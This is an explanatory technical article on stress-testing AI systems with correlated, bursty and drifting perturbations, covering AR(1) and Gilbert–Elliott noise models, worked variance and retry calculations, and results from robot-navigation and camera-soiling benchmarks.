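# Stress-testing AI systems under correlated and drifting perturbations

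## Perturbation tests and the independence assumption

A robustness test measures how much of its performance an AI system keeps when its conditions change. The tester runs the system under ordinary conditions, changes something in its inputs, features, actions, tools or surroundings, runs it again and compares the two scores. Each such change is a perturbation, and its size on a stated scale is its severity. Image classifiers, credit and medical models, robots and software agents are all tested this way, because the conditions they work in are rarely as clean as their training data.

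Many tests draw each perturbation independently from one fixed distribution. Real disturbances seldom behave this way. A fault present now will probably still be present a moment later, conditions can worsen over months, and some faults occur mainly when the system is already in difficulty. Stress-testing under correlated and drifting perturbations means including these patterns in the test and checking whether they change the result.

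### A camera with a dirty lens

Suppose a classifier labels road signs in images from a car's camera. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019), a work on detecting lens soiling, describes how tyres splash mud and water onto the lens and wind leaves dust there. Thick mud dries quickly and then stays in the same place in the image, while water and foam move about. According to *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022), droplets tend to move slowly, and opaque mud can block the camera completely until a cleaning system removes it. A dirty frame therefore usually follows another dirty frame.

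Testers simulate dirt on a camera lens in software. *NavTrust* (2026), a benchmark for navigating robots, overlays randomly placed blobs on the image or puts a black disc in the middle of it. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) perturbs recorded video to test visual SLAM systems, which build a map from camera images while tracking the camera's position. Its soiling module draws dark, soft-edged spots, sets severity by the number of spots (15, 40, 80 or 150) and keeps the pattern constant across frames. Its frame-drop module can remove frames at random with a set probability, between 10 and 50 percent in the experiments. The same toolkit therefore includes soiling that is fixed over time and frame drops that are independent of one another.

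With 150 spots, the position error of one system, ORB-SLAM3, barely changed on an outdoor driving sequence (0.133 to 0.134 metres) but rose from 0.010 to 0.060 metres on an indoor one. The camera set-ups also differed, so the number of spots is a poor guide to how much the error will increase in different settings. These figures also don't isolate the effect of spots staying in place, because the experiments include no run in which the same number of spots jumps to new places in every frame.

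### A distribution over whole sequences

The difference between lasting mud and jumping spots lies in the sequence, and a definition has to start there. Write dₜ for the perturbation at step t, and c for the context: the inputs, the state of the surroundings and the system's own actions. A perturbation process is a rule that assigns a probability to every whole sequence of perturbations, given the context:

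P(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ | c)

The chain rule of probability turns this into a product with one factor per step:

P(d₁, …, dₙ | c) = p₁(d₁ | c) × p₂(d₂ | d₁, c) × … × pₙ(dₙ | d₁, …, dₙ₋₁, c)

With an agent, the context at each step contains only what has happened up to then, and the tester specifies the factors one after another. Independent noise is the special case in which every factor loses its history, its context and its time index:

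P(d₁, …, dₙ | c) = p(d₁) × p(d₂) × … × p(dₙ)

The independence assumption can greatly understate the probability of a long run of perturbed inputs. Suppose 10 percent of all camera frames are dirty. If each frame's dirt is an independent draw, ten given consecutive frames are all dirty with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If instead the lens is dirty for the whole of one trip in ten, the probability is one in ten. The marginal distribution, meaning how often each perturbation value occurs overall, regardless of order or context, is the same in both cases.

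The product of identical factors assumes both that steps are independent and that the process is stationary, meaning that the rule generating the perturbations does not change over time. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a process is strictly stationary if shifting any set of time points by the same amount leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A process can meet one assumption without the other. For example, dirt that lasts the whole trip is stationary within the trip but perfectly correlated across steps. If new spots land in every frame independently of earlier ones, but in greater numbers each month, the process is independent but not stationary.

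Real perturbations can depart from independent noise in four ways, and each puts back something that the simple product left out.

- **Correlation over time.** The earlier perturbations stay in the factor. Mud in the last frame makes mud in this frame likely.
- **Change of regime, or drift.** The time index stays. A regime is a lasting condition with its own distribution of perturbations, such as a week on farm tracks after a month on tarmac. Drift can also be gradual, as when a lens coating wears.
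- **Dependence on context.** The c stays. Spray reaches the lens mostly on wet roads. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a driving dataset with simulated lens dirt, builds in a small version of this by weighting each dirt patch by the brightness of the image behind it.
- **Dependence between features or components.** Each dₜ is itself a list of values, one per camera, sensor or column of data, and these values move together. One splash can cover two neighbouring cameras.

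Disturbances that occur together can do more harm than their separate effects suggest. On the driving sequence in Hefny and colleagues' study, the heaviest rain raised the position error of the system S3PO-GS by about 23 percent and the heaviest soiling raised it by 33 percent, while the two combined raised it by 243 percent. These figures come from one system on 200 frames, averaged over three runs. Still, a test that samples rain and soiling independently could include the combination much less often than it occurs on a road where rain also causes soiling.

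Correlated perturbations can all belong to one regime, which changes only when the rule generating them changes. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step. The agent's observations differ from step to step, but there is no shift because the rule stays the same. A switch to two-cell moves would be a shift. By the same reasoning, mud that comes and goes at constant rates is a correlated but stationary process, and a new route with different rates is a new regime.

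### Where the disturbance enters

Perturbations enter at three levels. Input corruption alters the raw signal, here the pixels obscured by the mud. Feature shift alters the variables a model receives, such as table columns or a distance another program estimated from the image. Deployment drift alters the stream of cases, or the relation between cases and correct answers, while the system is in use.

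All four departures can occur at any level, but they are not equally visible at each. Persistence and context dependence are easy to see on a lens. Dependence between features is the main concern for tabular models, because their columns often measure related things. For example, a muddy camera may distort an object's estimated distance and width together. Regime change and drift dominate over long deployments, when the car moves to a country with different road signs or winter sets in.

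*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts for a supervised model in the usual way, by splitting the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and correct labels Y. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same, as when stop signs become rarer but look the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same, as when a new traffic law changes what an existing sign means.

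Light dirt on the lens is close to pure covariate shift. Heavy mud fits the scheme less well because once it hides the sign, the image no longer determines the label, so P(Y | X) may change too. The three terms also compare only the distributions before and after a change. They don't describe how fast the change happened or whether it will reverse, and a perturbation process has to specify both.

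### Three kinds of system under test

Whether the order of perturbations matters depends on what the system carries from one step to the next.

A fixed model that judges each case separately carries no information from one case to the next. Suppose the sign classifier is right on 95 percent of clean frames and 70 percent of dirty ones, and that dirt is unrelated to what is in the picture. If a tenth of all frames are dirty, its expected accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 percent, whether the dirty frames are scattered or fill whole trips. Correlation over time does not change this average, but it does change how widely the results of single trips vary around it. The average can change if dirt depends on context, for example if mud arrives mostly at junctions where the signs are already hard to read.

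In test-time adaptation, a model keeps learning from unlabelled inputs during use, so its updated parameters carry over from one input to the next. One common method, self-training, treats the model's own predictions as correct labels and adjusts the parameters to fit them. In *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time*, Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2022) explain why earlier inputs then matter. Small, gradual changes leave most of these labels correct, so the model can adapt, but a large jump produces many wrong labels, and the errors can accumulate over a long sequence of changing conditions. The same dirty frames can therefore produce a different model if they arrive in a different order.

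Even noise that is independent at every step can have lasting effects on an agent, because the agent's actions affect what it observes later. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens at each step in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. A "disruptor" may alter the observed state, the agent chooses an action based on what it observes, another disruptor may alter that action, and the environment changes in response. For example, a car that misreads a sign may turn down a different street and encounter images that it would never have seen in a run without noise.

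The SLAM systems fall between these cases. Their programs can stay fixed, but they keep a map and a position estimate in memory, so their current output depends on earlier inputs. A mistake therefore damages later estimates, but it does not change the later images, because the video is recorded.

For agents there are also more places where something can change. Wibowo and colleagues split one step of interaction into five components: the initial state, how states produce observations, the implementation of the agent's policy, the dynamics of the environment, and the reward. A dirty lens changes how states produce observations, and none of the studies they selected for comparison tested that kind of shift. They argue that a robustness claim should extend only to the components and changes that someone has tested.

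### The pattern that ImageNet-C set

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the common form of test for image classifiers. It defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over a distribution of corruptions, which is meant to approximate how often each occurs in the world. Its dataset, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each type has five severity levels, giving 75 versions of the test set. Four extra types are provided for validation, including "spatter", which simulates rain or mud on a lens.

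The scoring treats every type and severity separately, with one error rate for each of the 75 versions. Each type's ratio is the sum of the classifier's five error rates divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios, in percent. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 76.7 against AlexNet's 100.

This design made results from different laboratories comparable, but it also built in some assumptions. The average gives every corruption type the same weight, so the score doesn't reflect the real frequencies in the definition. Where possible, the corruption is generated separately for each image, so every photograph in the fog set has its own fog cloud. The images have no order, so the score doesn't capture the effect of a spell of bad weather. Researchers later strung ImageNet-C images into long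 streams to represent such spells.

The companion dataset, ImageNet-P, does contain sequences. Each has more than 30 frames, made from one image with one of ten kinds of mild perturbation. For eight kinds, including brightness, rotation and a slide of one pixel at a time, each frame is a perturbation of the frame before. For the other two, which are kinds of noise, each frame is the clean image plus new noise. The main measure is the flip probability, which is how often the classifier's top answer changes from one frame to the next or, for noise, differs from its answer on the clean image. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its top answer between neighbouring frames 15.6 percent of the time when the image was slowly changing scale.

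This made the score depend on the order of the frames, although the classifier still classified each frame separately. Flip probability also measures how steady the predictions are, regardless of whether they are correct. A classifier that misreads a muddy sign the same way for 30 frames has a flip probability of zero.

### Why independent noise remains in use

Independent Gaussian noise is still a common choice. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add it to the numeric inputs of trained networks on five datasets, including heart-disease records, measurements of breast-cancer cells and handwritten digits. They add separate noise to each numeric feature, scaled to that feature's spread, and leave categorical features unchanged. They measure robustness as the smallest bound that the network's error stays below with a chosen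 probability, 95 percent in the experiments. They compute this bound for noise sizes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which gives a curve of error against severity. *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty control and robotics tasks, has Gaussian and bounded uniform noise as its default options for random disturbance. It also offers adversarial disturbances, altered dynamics and disruptors that act once per episode or at intervals.

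Independent noise is simple to test with because a single number sets its severity and the tester needs no access to the model's internals. Levene and Harris list simplicity and low computing requirements as advantages of their method. Another laboratory can repeat the test if it knows the distribution, the noise size and the random seed. Comparing methods requires a shared procedure, but Gu and colleagues complain that researchers often evaluate robust agents in one-off environments that may be tailored to the algorithm under test. Even someone who doubts the independence assumption can use independent noise as the control for a test with correlated perturbations, since the control needs the same marginal distribution with a different dependence structure.

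The independence assumption does the least harm when a fixed model has one input, and the harm grows as the model gains inputs or changes. The 30 inputs in the breast-cancer data describe the geometry and texture of cell nuclei, and adding independent noise to each can produce combinations of measurements that no nucleus has. A model's error on such a combination may reveal little about real measurement faults.

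Duration also has no natural place in a test of independent draws, though it can be decisive for a camera on the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US vehicle safety regulator, covers nine crashes of Tesla cars with the company's camera-based driver-assistance system. It concerns glare and airborne obscurants, not mud on the lens. In the crashes reviewed, the system failed to detect the impaired view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA then asked Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), for the time between an obstruction first coming into view and the system recognising it. A tester can measure that interval only if the obstruction persists.

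## How persistence changes the effect of noise of the same size

The fixed road-sign classifier had the same expected accuracy whether the dirty frames were scattered or filled whole trips. The general reason is that expectations add. Let rₜ be 1 if the model is right on case t and 0 if it is wrong. Then

E[(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n] = (E[r₁] + E[r₂] + … + E[rₙ]) / n

This holds whether or not the cases are independent, because each term on the right depends only on how likely each combination of input and perturbation is at step t. Two tests with the same marginal distribution therefore have the same expected accuracy if the perturbations are unrelated to the inputs in both.

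Persistence starts to matter when the harm depends on several cases together, and it can then either increase or reduce that harm. Suppose a road sign is visible for ten frames, a tenth of all frames are dirty as before, and the classifier misreads every dirty frame and no clean one. If the car misses the sign only when it misreads all ten frames, the earlier odds apply, and it misses the sign on one approach in ten billion with independent dirt and one in ten with dirt that lasts the whole trip. But if a single misread frame makes the car brake needlessly, independent dirt causes this on 65 percent of approaches (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and lasting dirt on 10 percent.

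Persistence can also matter when the system has memory. A robot, for example, starts each step where the last one ended, so the effect of many small pushes depends on how they add up.

### Noise with a correlation time

The usual model of noise that persists for a while is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

xₖ = a xₖ₋₁ + s √(1 − a²) eₖ

Here xₖ is the perturbation at step k, eₖ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the last perturbation carries over. The square root keeps the size constant. If xₖ₋₁ has variance s², then xₖ has variance a²s² + (1 − a²)s² = s². A tester can therefore change a without changing the marginal distribution, as a matched control requires.

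The correlation between two perturbations h steps apart is aʰ. The correlation time τ is the number of steps it takes for this correlation to fall to 1/e, or about 37 percent, so a = e^(−1/τ). The noise is independent from step to step when a = 0, and approaches a constant offset throughout the run as a approaches 1.

In continuous time the same model is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, dx/dt = −b x + w, where w is white noise, which has no memory. Sabatini (2026), in *The hidden cost of correlated noise*, explains that the damping term −b x pulls the value back towards its mean. The variance settles at a finite level, whereas in a random walk it grows without limit. The correlation time is 1/b, and sampling the process every ΔT seconds gives exactly an AR(1) process with a = e^(−bΔT). The value of a therefore means little without the time step. A tester who doubles the frame rate has to replace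 a with √a to keep the same physical disturbance.

### How the pushes add up

Let Sₙ be the sum of n perturbations. Its variance is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of steps. There are n pairings of a step with itself, each contributing s², and 2(n − h) ordered pairs at each distance h, each contributing s²aʰ:

Var(Sₙ) = s² [n + 2 Σ (n − h) aʰ], summing over h from 1 to n − 1

When n is much larger than τ, almost every step has its full set of correlated neighbours on both sides, and contributes s²(1 + 2a + 2a² + …). That series equals (1 + a)/(1 − a), so

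Var(Sₙ) ≈ n s² (1 + a)/(1 − a)

Independent zero-mean noise with standard deviation s at each step adds up to a variance of n s² after n steps. A constant push of size s moves the total by ns, so its mean square is n²s². If the noise has correlation aᵏ between steps k apart, with 0 < a < 1, the variance of the total is approximately n s²(1 + a)/(1 − a) for large n. The exact variance is smaller by 2a(1 − aⁿ)s²/(1 − a)², because steps near the ends have fewer neighbours.

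The variance-inflation factor, (1 + a)/(1 − a), is 8.0 for a correlation time of 4 steps and 20 for 10 steps. It is close to 2τ when the correlation time τ is more than a few steps. After 100 steps of size 1, the typical distance from the start is 10 for independent noise, 28 for noise with a correlation time of 4, and 100 for a constant push. Unlike a constant push, correlated noise still averages out over a long enough run. *Fade to... Red?* (2026), a work on how robots explore while learning, illustrates the effect with a Fetch robot arm. It makes increasingly correlated versions of one white-noise sequence, and these move the arm more smoothly and over a wider area.

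### A constant push against a gust

In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) compared persistent and fluctuating disturbances in simulation. They tested three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motion commands: Uni-NaVid (7 billion parameters), LightNav-0 (4 billion) and OmTrackVLA (0.6 billion). Each had to steer a Spot robot to follow a walking person who matched a description. A run lasted at most 300 steps and succeeded if the robot still had the person in view and within three metres at the end, without having come too close.

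The test used 2,102 episodes in three sets of simulated buildings: 721 in MP3D, 684 in HM3D and 697 in HSSD. The researchers excluded 8 episodes for Uni-NaVid, 107 for LightNav-0 and 104 for OmTrackVLA because a simulator fault had moved the robot to another place. They paired each disturbed run with an undisturbed run of the same episode, and used the same disturbance for all three models in a given episode.

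After each commanded step, the simulator moves the robot's body a little further. The camera images are unaltered, so they show how the robot really moved. The constant push, called a current, shifts the robot by the same distance in the same direction at every step, as on a slope or in a stream. The gust is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process along each horizontal axis, with zero mean and a correlation time of 4 steps. Both have the same root-mean-square size (the square root of the average squared shift), which at top severity is 0.09 metres, or 48 percent of Uni-NaVid's normal step. A third disturbance, the veer, turns the robot by up to 4.3 degrees per step to the same side whenever it drives, as a worn wheel would.

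The researchers also turned the robot until the person was out of view, either in one step (sudden target loss) or with the same total rotation spread over three to five steps (smooth target loss).

The table shows the percentage of clean success that each disturbance removed at top severity, pooled over the three sets of buildings. The brackets show 95 percent intervals, which Zlotnikov and colleagues calculated by resampling whole scenes because episodes in the same building share a layout.

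| | Uni-NaVid | LightNav-0 | OmTrackVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success rate | 61.6 | 91.5 | 78.0 |
| Lost to constant push | 66.1 (62.3–69.6) | 47.5 (44.0–50.7) | 58.7 (54.9–62.2) |
| Lost to gust | 35.9 (32.5–38.9) | 18.6 (16.4–21.0) | 33.2 (30.6–35.6) |
| Lost to veer | 53.7 (48.2–58.6) | 6.6 (5.0–8.4) | 79.7 (76.4–82.4) |
| Lost to sudden target loss | 71.6 (67.9–74.8) | 90.6 (88.2–92.5) | 95.4 (93.8–96.6) |
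| Lost to smooth target loss | 61.4 (57.3–65.0) | 44.1 (40.7–47.0) | 90.4 (88.2–92.1) |

The push removed between 1.8 and 2.6 times as much success as the gust, and the two intervals are far apart for every model. Resampling scenes instead of single episodes changed no interval bound by more than 2.4 points. The direction also holds at lower severities. Across three models, three sets of buildings and four severities, the push reduced success more than the gust did in 35 of 36 comparisons. The exception is LightNav-0 on HSSD at the lowest severity, where both reduced success by between 3 and 4 points.

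The comparison does not isolate persistence as cleanly as the researchers claim. They ran no version with independent noise, so the experiment compares a short correlation time with an endless one and does not show how much more harm a correlation time of 4 steps does than no correlation. The two disturbances also have the same mean square but different distributions. The push is exactly 0.09 metres at every step, while the gust, by definition, is below 0.075 metres at half of its steps and above 0.18 metres at about 2 percent of them. Shuffling the steps of each gust sequence would have given a control with exactly the same values and almost no correlation.

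The models also differ in which disturbance affects them most. Of push, gust and veer, the push reduced Uni-NaVid's success the most and the veer reduced OmTrackVLA's the most, so a test using only one of those two disturbances would rank the two models in the wrong order for the other. LightNav-0 lost the least success under all three, but sudden target loss reduced its success by 91 percent.

How often each model was exposed to the disturbance explains only part of this. The veer acts only while the robot drives, which was 57 percent of steps for Uni-NaVid, 80 percent for LightNav-0 and 96 percent for OmTrackVLA. LightNav-0 was therefore exposed to the veer more often than Uni-NaVid, yet it lost far less.

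Exposure matters more for target loss. The rotation occurs only while the robot is following the person and has them near the centre of the image. At top severity, it occurred at least once in about 80 percent of Uni-NaVid's episodes, compared with 97 percent for LightNav-0 and 94 percent for OmTrackVLA. When only those episodes are counted, Uni-NaVid's loss rises from 72 to 81 percent for sudden target loss and from 61 to 69 percent for smooth target loss. The other two models' figures hardly change.

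Smooth target loss did less harm than sudden loss, although the total rotation was the same. The gap was widest for LightNav-0, which found the person again within 20 steps in 68 to 78 percent of cases after a smooth loss and in 21 to 29 percent after a sudden one. The gap was small for OmTrackVLA. Spreading a disturbance over several steps gives a model time to react, which helps only if the model can use that time.

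### Does displacement explain the difference?

Zlotnikov and colleagues report how far the injected shifts carried the robot in total, which allows a check of the variance formula. At top severity each push is 0.48 of a robot step, and the median total on HSSD was 29.9 robot steps, which implies about 62 steps per episode. With τ = 4, a is 0.779 and the inflation factor is 8.0. The gust acts along two axes, and the median distance of such a process is about 0.83 times its root-mean-square distance. The rest is arithmetic, using the exact formula and distances in robot steps:

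| | Steps implied by push | Push, reported | Gust, calculated | Gust, reported | Independent noise, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3D | 74 | 35.7 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| HM3D | 58 | 27.9 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| HSSD | 62 | 29.9 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 3.2 |

The formula fits, except that the calculated gust distances are 3 to 8 percent too low, possibly because fewer gust episodes end early in failure, which gives the noise longer to act. The gust carried the robot about three times as far as expected from independent noise of the same size, and the push carried it more than three times as far as the gust did.

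Total displacement cannot be the whole explanation, however. At the lowest severity the push is a third as strong, which over 62 steps still adds up to about 10 robot steps, slightly more than the strongest gust. Yet the strongest gust reduced success more for every model in every set of buildings, by 13 to 32 percentage points, against 1 to 17 for the weakest push. The results across severity levels suggest that both persistence and the magnitude of displacement matter, although the researchers attribute the harm to persistence rather than magnitude.

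One reason is that the robot steers back, so the sum of the shifts is not its actual error. Suppose it removes a fraction c of its position error at every step, and write λ for 1 − c. The error is then yₖ = λyₖ₋₁ + xₖ, and in the long run its mean square is

s² (1 + aλ) / [(1 − λ²)(1 − aλ)]

With c = 0.1, the typical error is 2.3s under independent noise, 5.5s under a gust with τ = 4, and 10s under a constant push. With c = 0.5, the corresponding errors are 1.2s, 1.7s and 2s. This robot is idealised and has no connection to the three models, but it shows that persistence has to be measured against the time a system takes to correct itself. A correlation time of 4 steps is long for a system that corrects itself within two steps, but short for one that takes fifty and accumulates the disturbances that arrive in the meantime.

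### When persistence makes a disturbance easier to cancel

A persistent disturbance is also more predictable. If a controller can measure the last perturbation of an AR(1) process, the best prediction of the next one is a xₖ₋₁. Subtracting this prediction leaves only the new random part, which has variance s²(1 − a²). For independent noise this is the whole variance, so the measurement doesn't help. It is 39 percent of the variance for τ = 4 and zero for a constant perturbation.

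Integral control exploits the persistence of a disturbance without explicitly predicting it. Under a constant push of size s, a robot that only corrects by c times its current error settles at an offset of s/c, because with no error it would make no correction. An integral controller also adds up its past errors and acts on the total, which keeps growing until the correction equals the push and the offset disappears.

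Robots that run learned policies can similarly correct for errors caused by an arm's wear, payload and temperature. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that measures the difference between the motion the policy commanded and the motion the arm made. The method subtracts this difference from the command to get a new target, then trains a small set of added parameters towards that target while the robot works. On two physical arms with different histories of use, the average success rate rose by more than 30 percentage points. The paper relates the method to disturbance observers, which estimate a disturbance from feedback and cancel it, and to adaptive control, which estimates unknown parameters during operation.

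In *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026), a policy receives recordings of up to two of its own earlier attempts on a new workstation. Success dropped from 95 percent on the training station to 70 and 10 percent on two uncalibrated ones. The recordings raised those rates to 90 and 50 percent. One set of recordings per station is enough because the hardware error stays the same. If the error varied independently between attempts, earlier attempts would contain no information about the next error.

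*RoboThink* (2026) describes a language-model agent that makes the same inference explicitly when it reviews a robot arm's recent movements. In one example, the errors had the same sign on every axis in two successive stretches of motion. The agent attributed them to a constant actuator bias instead of random tracking noise and recommended a correction in the opposite direction. It estimated the bias at 0.05 to 0.15 per axis, and the true value was 0.1 on each.

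These experiments show that persistent errors can be corrected, but not that they do less harm than independent noise of the same size, because none of the experiments included such noise. Results from LightNav-0 hint that persistent errors may do less harm. It lost 6.6 percent of its success to the constant veer and 18.6 percent to the zero-mean gust, but the veer is a rotation and the gust a shift, so their sizes are not comparable. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that the model counters gradual rotation as long as the person stays in view.

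Models do not automatically cancel a constant push, even when they have information about it. The same researchers could recover both the push and the gust from the visual features of all three models, yet the push did more harm. They then fine-tuned Uni-NaVid in four ways on episodes with sudden random rotations. All four raised success under gusts, but none gave a significant overall gain under the constant push. The training data contained neither pushes nor gusts, and the researchers recommend including them.

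Cancelling slow disturbances can also add fast noise. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off for the mirrors of the LIGO gravitational-wave detector. Stronger control at low frequencies holds the mirrors steadier against ground motion, which needs active correction below about 3 hertz. But the controller also passes sensor noise on to the mirrors between 10 and 30 hertz, where the detector takes measurements. A learned controller reduced this noise more than thirtyfold while holding the mirrors about as steady as before, so the existing controller still had room for improvement.

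### Offsets that the system cannot see

An arm that measures its own motion can compare it with the command, but a persistent sensor error is harder to deal with if there is nothing independent to check the sensor against. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) studied simulated robot arms that learn to handle objects from human demonstrations, with independent noise added to readings of the object's position during training. The policies learned to discount the noisy reading because, in the demonstrations, the arm's own position also indicates where the object is. They gave the reading a weight of V/(V + s²), where s² is the variance of the reading noise and V is the error variance of the estimate based on the arm. One group trained with 12 millimetres of noise gave it a weight of 0.25.

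On recorded demonstrations, this discount protects against a false reading. Malili then let the policies move the arm themselves and shifted every reading in an episode by 10 millimetres. In all 15 policies that passed the preset checks, the arm's aim followed the shift more closely than expected from the weight, and in 8 it followed almost completely. Until the gripper touches the object, a constant offset produces the same inputs as an object that really has moved 10 millimetres, so the policy cannot detect the error. A policy can reduce independent errors by averaging, because they differ from one reading to the next.

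Correlation makes averaging less effective. The variance of a mean of n readings is Var(Sₙ)/n², so the inflation factor applies here as well, and as Sabatini notes, sampling faster than the correlation time adds little new information. Averaging four independent readings removes 75 percent of the noise variance, but with a = 0.78 it removes only about 25 percent. Another of Malili's experiments tested this with a matched control. Policies trained with 12 millimetres of independent noise kept 19 percent of their normal sensitivity to the reading if they saw one frame and 49 percent if they saw four. With AR(1) noise of the same size and a = 0.78, the figures were 27 and 41 percent. The extra frames made the reading more useful in both cases, but less so when the errors were correlated. It remains unexplained why policies that saw only one frame relied more on correlated readings than on independent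 ones.

*From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026), which describes teaching a humanoid robot to dance, reports that a legged robot's position estimate drifts and holds offsets as well as jittering. A policy trained with the standard zero-mean noise at each step still relied on that estimate. On the real robot, it followed a false position, drifted sideways and, in a dance with long stretches on one leg, fell. The developers then trained a version with drifting offsets in the noise. This version scored lower in simulation, with a reward of 35.4 against 40.3, because it had learned to discount the position estimate, but they found it strictly better on the real robot.

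## Modelling bursts, regime changes and gradual drift

AR(1) noise suits disturbances that vary in size from step to step, such as gusts. It is less suited to modelling software tools, which usually either work or fail, and it cannot represent a permanent change. For these cases, testers use other generators, with a few parameters that set how often a disturbance occurs, how long it lasts and whether its distribution changes over time.

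### A tool that works or fails

The usual model of bursts is the Gilbert–Elliott model, which comes from work on communication channels. At every step the system is in a good or a bad state. It moves from good to bad with probability p and from bad to good with probability r. The next state depends only on the present one, which makes the model a Markov chain. In the simplest version every call fails in the bad state and none fails in the good state. The long-run share of faults L and the mean burst length B are then

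L = p / (p + r) and B = 1 / r

A tester who wants a particular fault rate and burst length turns these formulas around: r = 1/B and p = Lr/(1 − L).

*Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) describes a network emulator that skipped this conversion. The emulator imitates poor connections so that testers can run AI services over them. One revision used the intended loss rate directly as p. By the formula, a profile meant to lose 1 percent of packets would lose 2.8 percent, and one meant to lose 3 percent would lose 7.0 percent. Another setting was meant to correlate random losses but nearly eliminated them. With a nominal loss rate of 0.1 percent and a correlation of 25 percent, the algorithm produced no losses in ten million draws. A tester should therefore count the faults a generator produces before comparing them with independent faults at the same nominal rate.

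The correlation between faults h steps apart is aʰ, where a = 1 − p − r, so the chain has a correlation time, as AR(1) noise does. Faults are independent when a is zero. *A Neural Vocoder Based Packet Loss Concealment Algorithm* (2022), which deals with gaps in speech calls, uses a as its measure of burstiness.

The fault rate depends only on the ratio of p to r, so many pairs of values give the same rate with different burst lengths. One of these pairs gives independent faults. *The Burst Failure Influence on the H∞ Norm* (2018) uses this to compare bursty and independent losses in a control system at equal long-run rates. *L, Q, R, and T* (2021) tested four methods of measuring packet loss from outside a connection, holding loss at 1 percent while lengthening the bursts. Three of the methods became less accurate, partly because a long burst can wipe out a whole measuring period without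 being detected.

The chain is stationary if each run starts in the bad state with probability L, that state's long-run share. If every run starts in the good state, faults are rarer at first, so the process is not stationary.

In the fuller version of the model, calls fail with probability f in the bad state and g in the good state, so the fault rate is (pf + rg)/(p + r). Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) use intermittent faults of this kind in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. Each fault lasts for a random number of calls and affects each call with a fixed probability.

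### Ten calls, with and without retries

The effect of bursts on a whole task depends on what the system does after a fault. As a calculated example, suppose faults hit 10 percent of an agent's tool calls and a task needs ten successful calls. In the bursty case, the mean burst length is 20, so r = 0.05 and a faulty tool stays faulty with probability 0.95. This gives p = 0.1 × 0.05 / 0.9 = 0.0056. Each attempt advances the chain by one step.

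Without retries, a task succeeds only if all ten calls do. Under independent faults, the probability of this is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. Under bursts, the tool must be working at the first call and stay working for nine more steps, so the probability is 0.9 × (1 − 0.0056)⁹ = 0.86. More tasks succeed under bursts because the same fault rate is concentrated in fewer tasks.

If the agent can instead retry each failed call immediately, up to twice, a call fails under independent faults with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and the task succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰ = 0.99. Under bursts, if the first attempt fails, both retries fail with probability 0.95² = 0.90. The first call fails with probability 0.090, and each later call fails with probability 0.0050 if the previous one succeeded, so the task succeeds with probability 0.910 × 0.995⁹ = 0.87.

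| Percentage of tasks that succeed | Independent faults | Bursts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per call | 35 | 86 |
| Up to three immediate attempts | 99 | 87 |
| Up to three attempts, 20 steps apart | 99 | 98 |

Compared with independent faults, bursts raise the success rate of systems that fail after any single fault, but lower it for systems that rely on retries. The drop for systems that retry is larger on longer tasks. When a task makes 100 calls and each call is allowed three immediate attempts, 90 percent of tasks succeed under independent faults and 55 percent under bursts.

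The last row of the table shows the effect of waiting. A tool that is faulty now will also be faulty k steps later with probability L + (1 − L)aᵏ, which is 0.95 after one step and 0.39 after 20. The number of calls in a burst therefore depends on how quickly the calls follow one another. *Exploiting the Path Propagation Time Differences in Multipath Transmission with FEC* (2009) reports much burstier losses on the same network path when packets were 5 milliseconds apart than when they were 100 milliseconds apart. Its model uses continuous time and gives the mean burst length in seconds. Continuous time is also safer for modelling agents, because their calls may be milliseconds or minutes apart.

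The success rate also depends on the tool's state at the start of each task. If the test software resets the tool to the good state before each task, success without retries rises from 86 to 95 percent, because no task begins in the middle of a burst.

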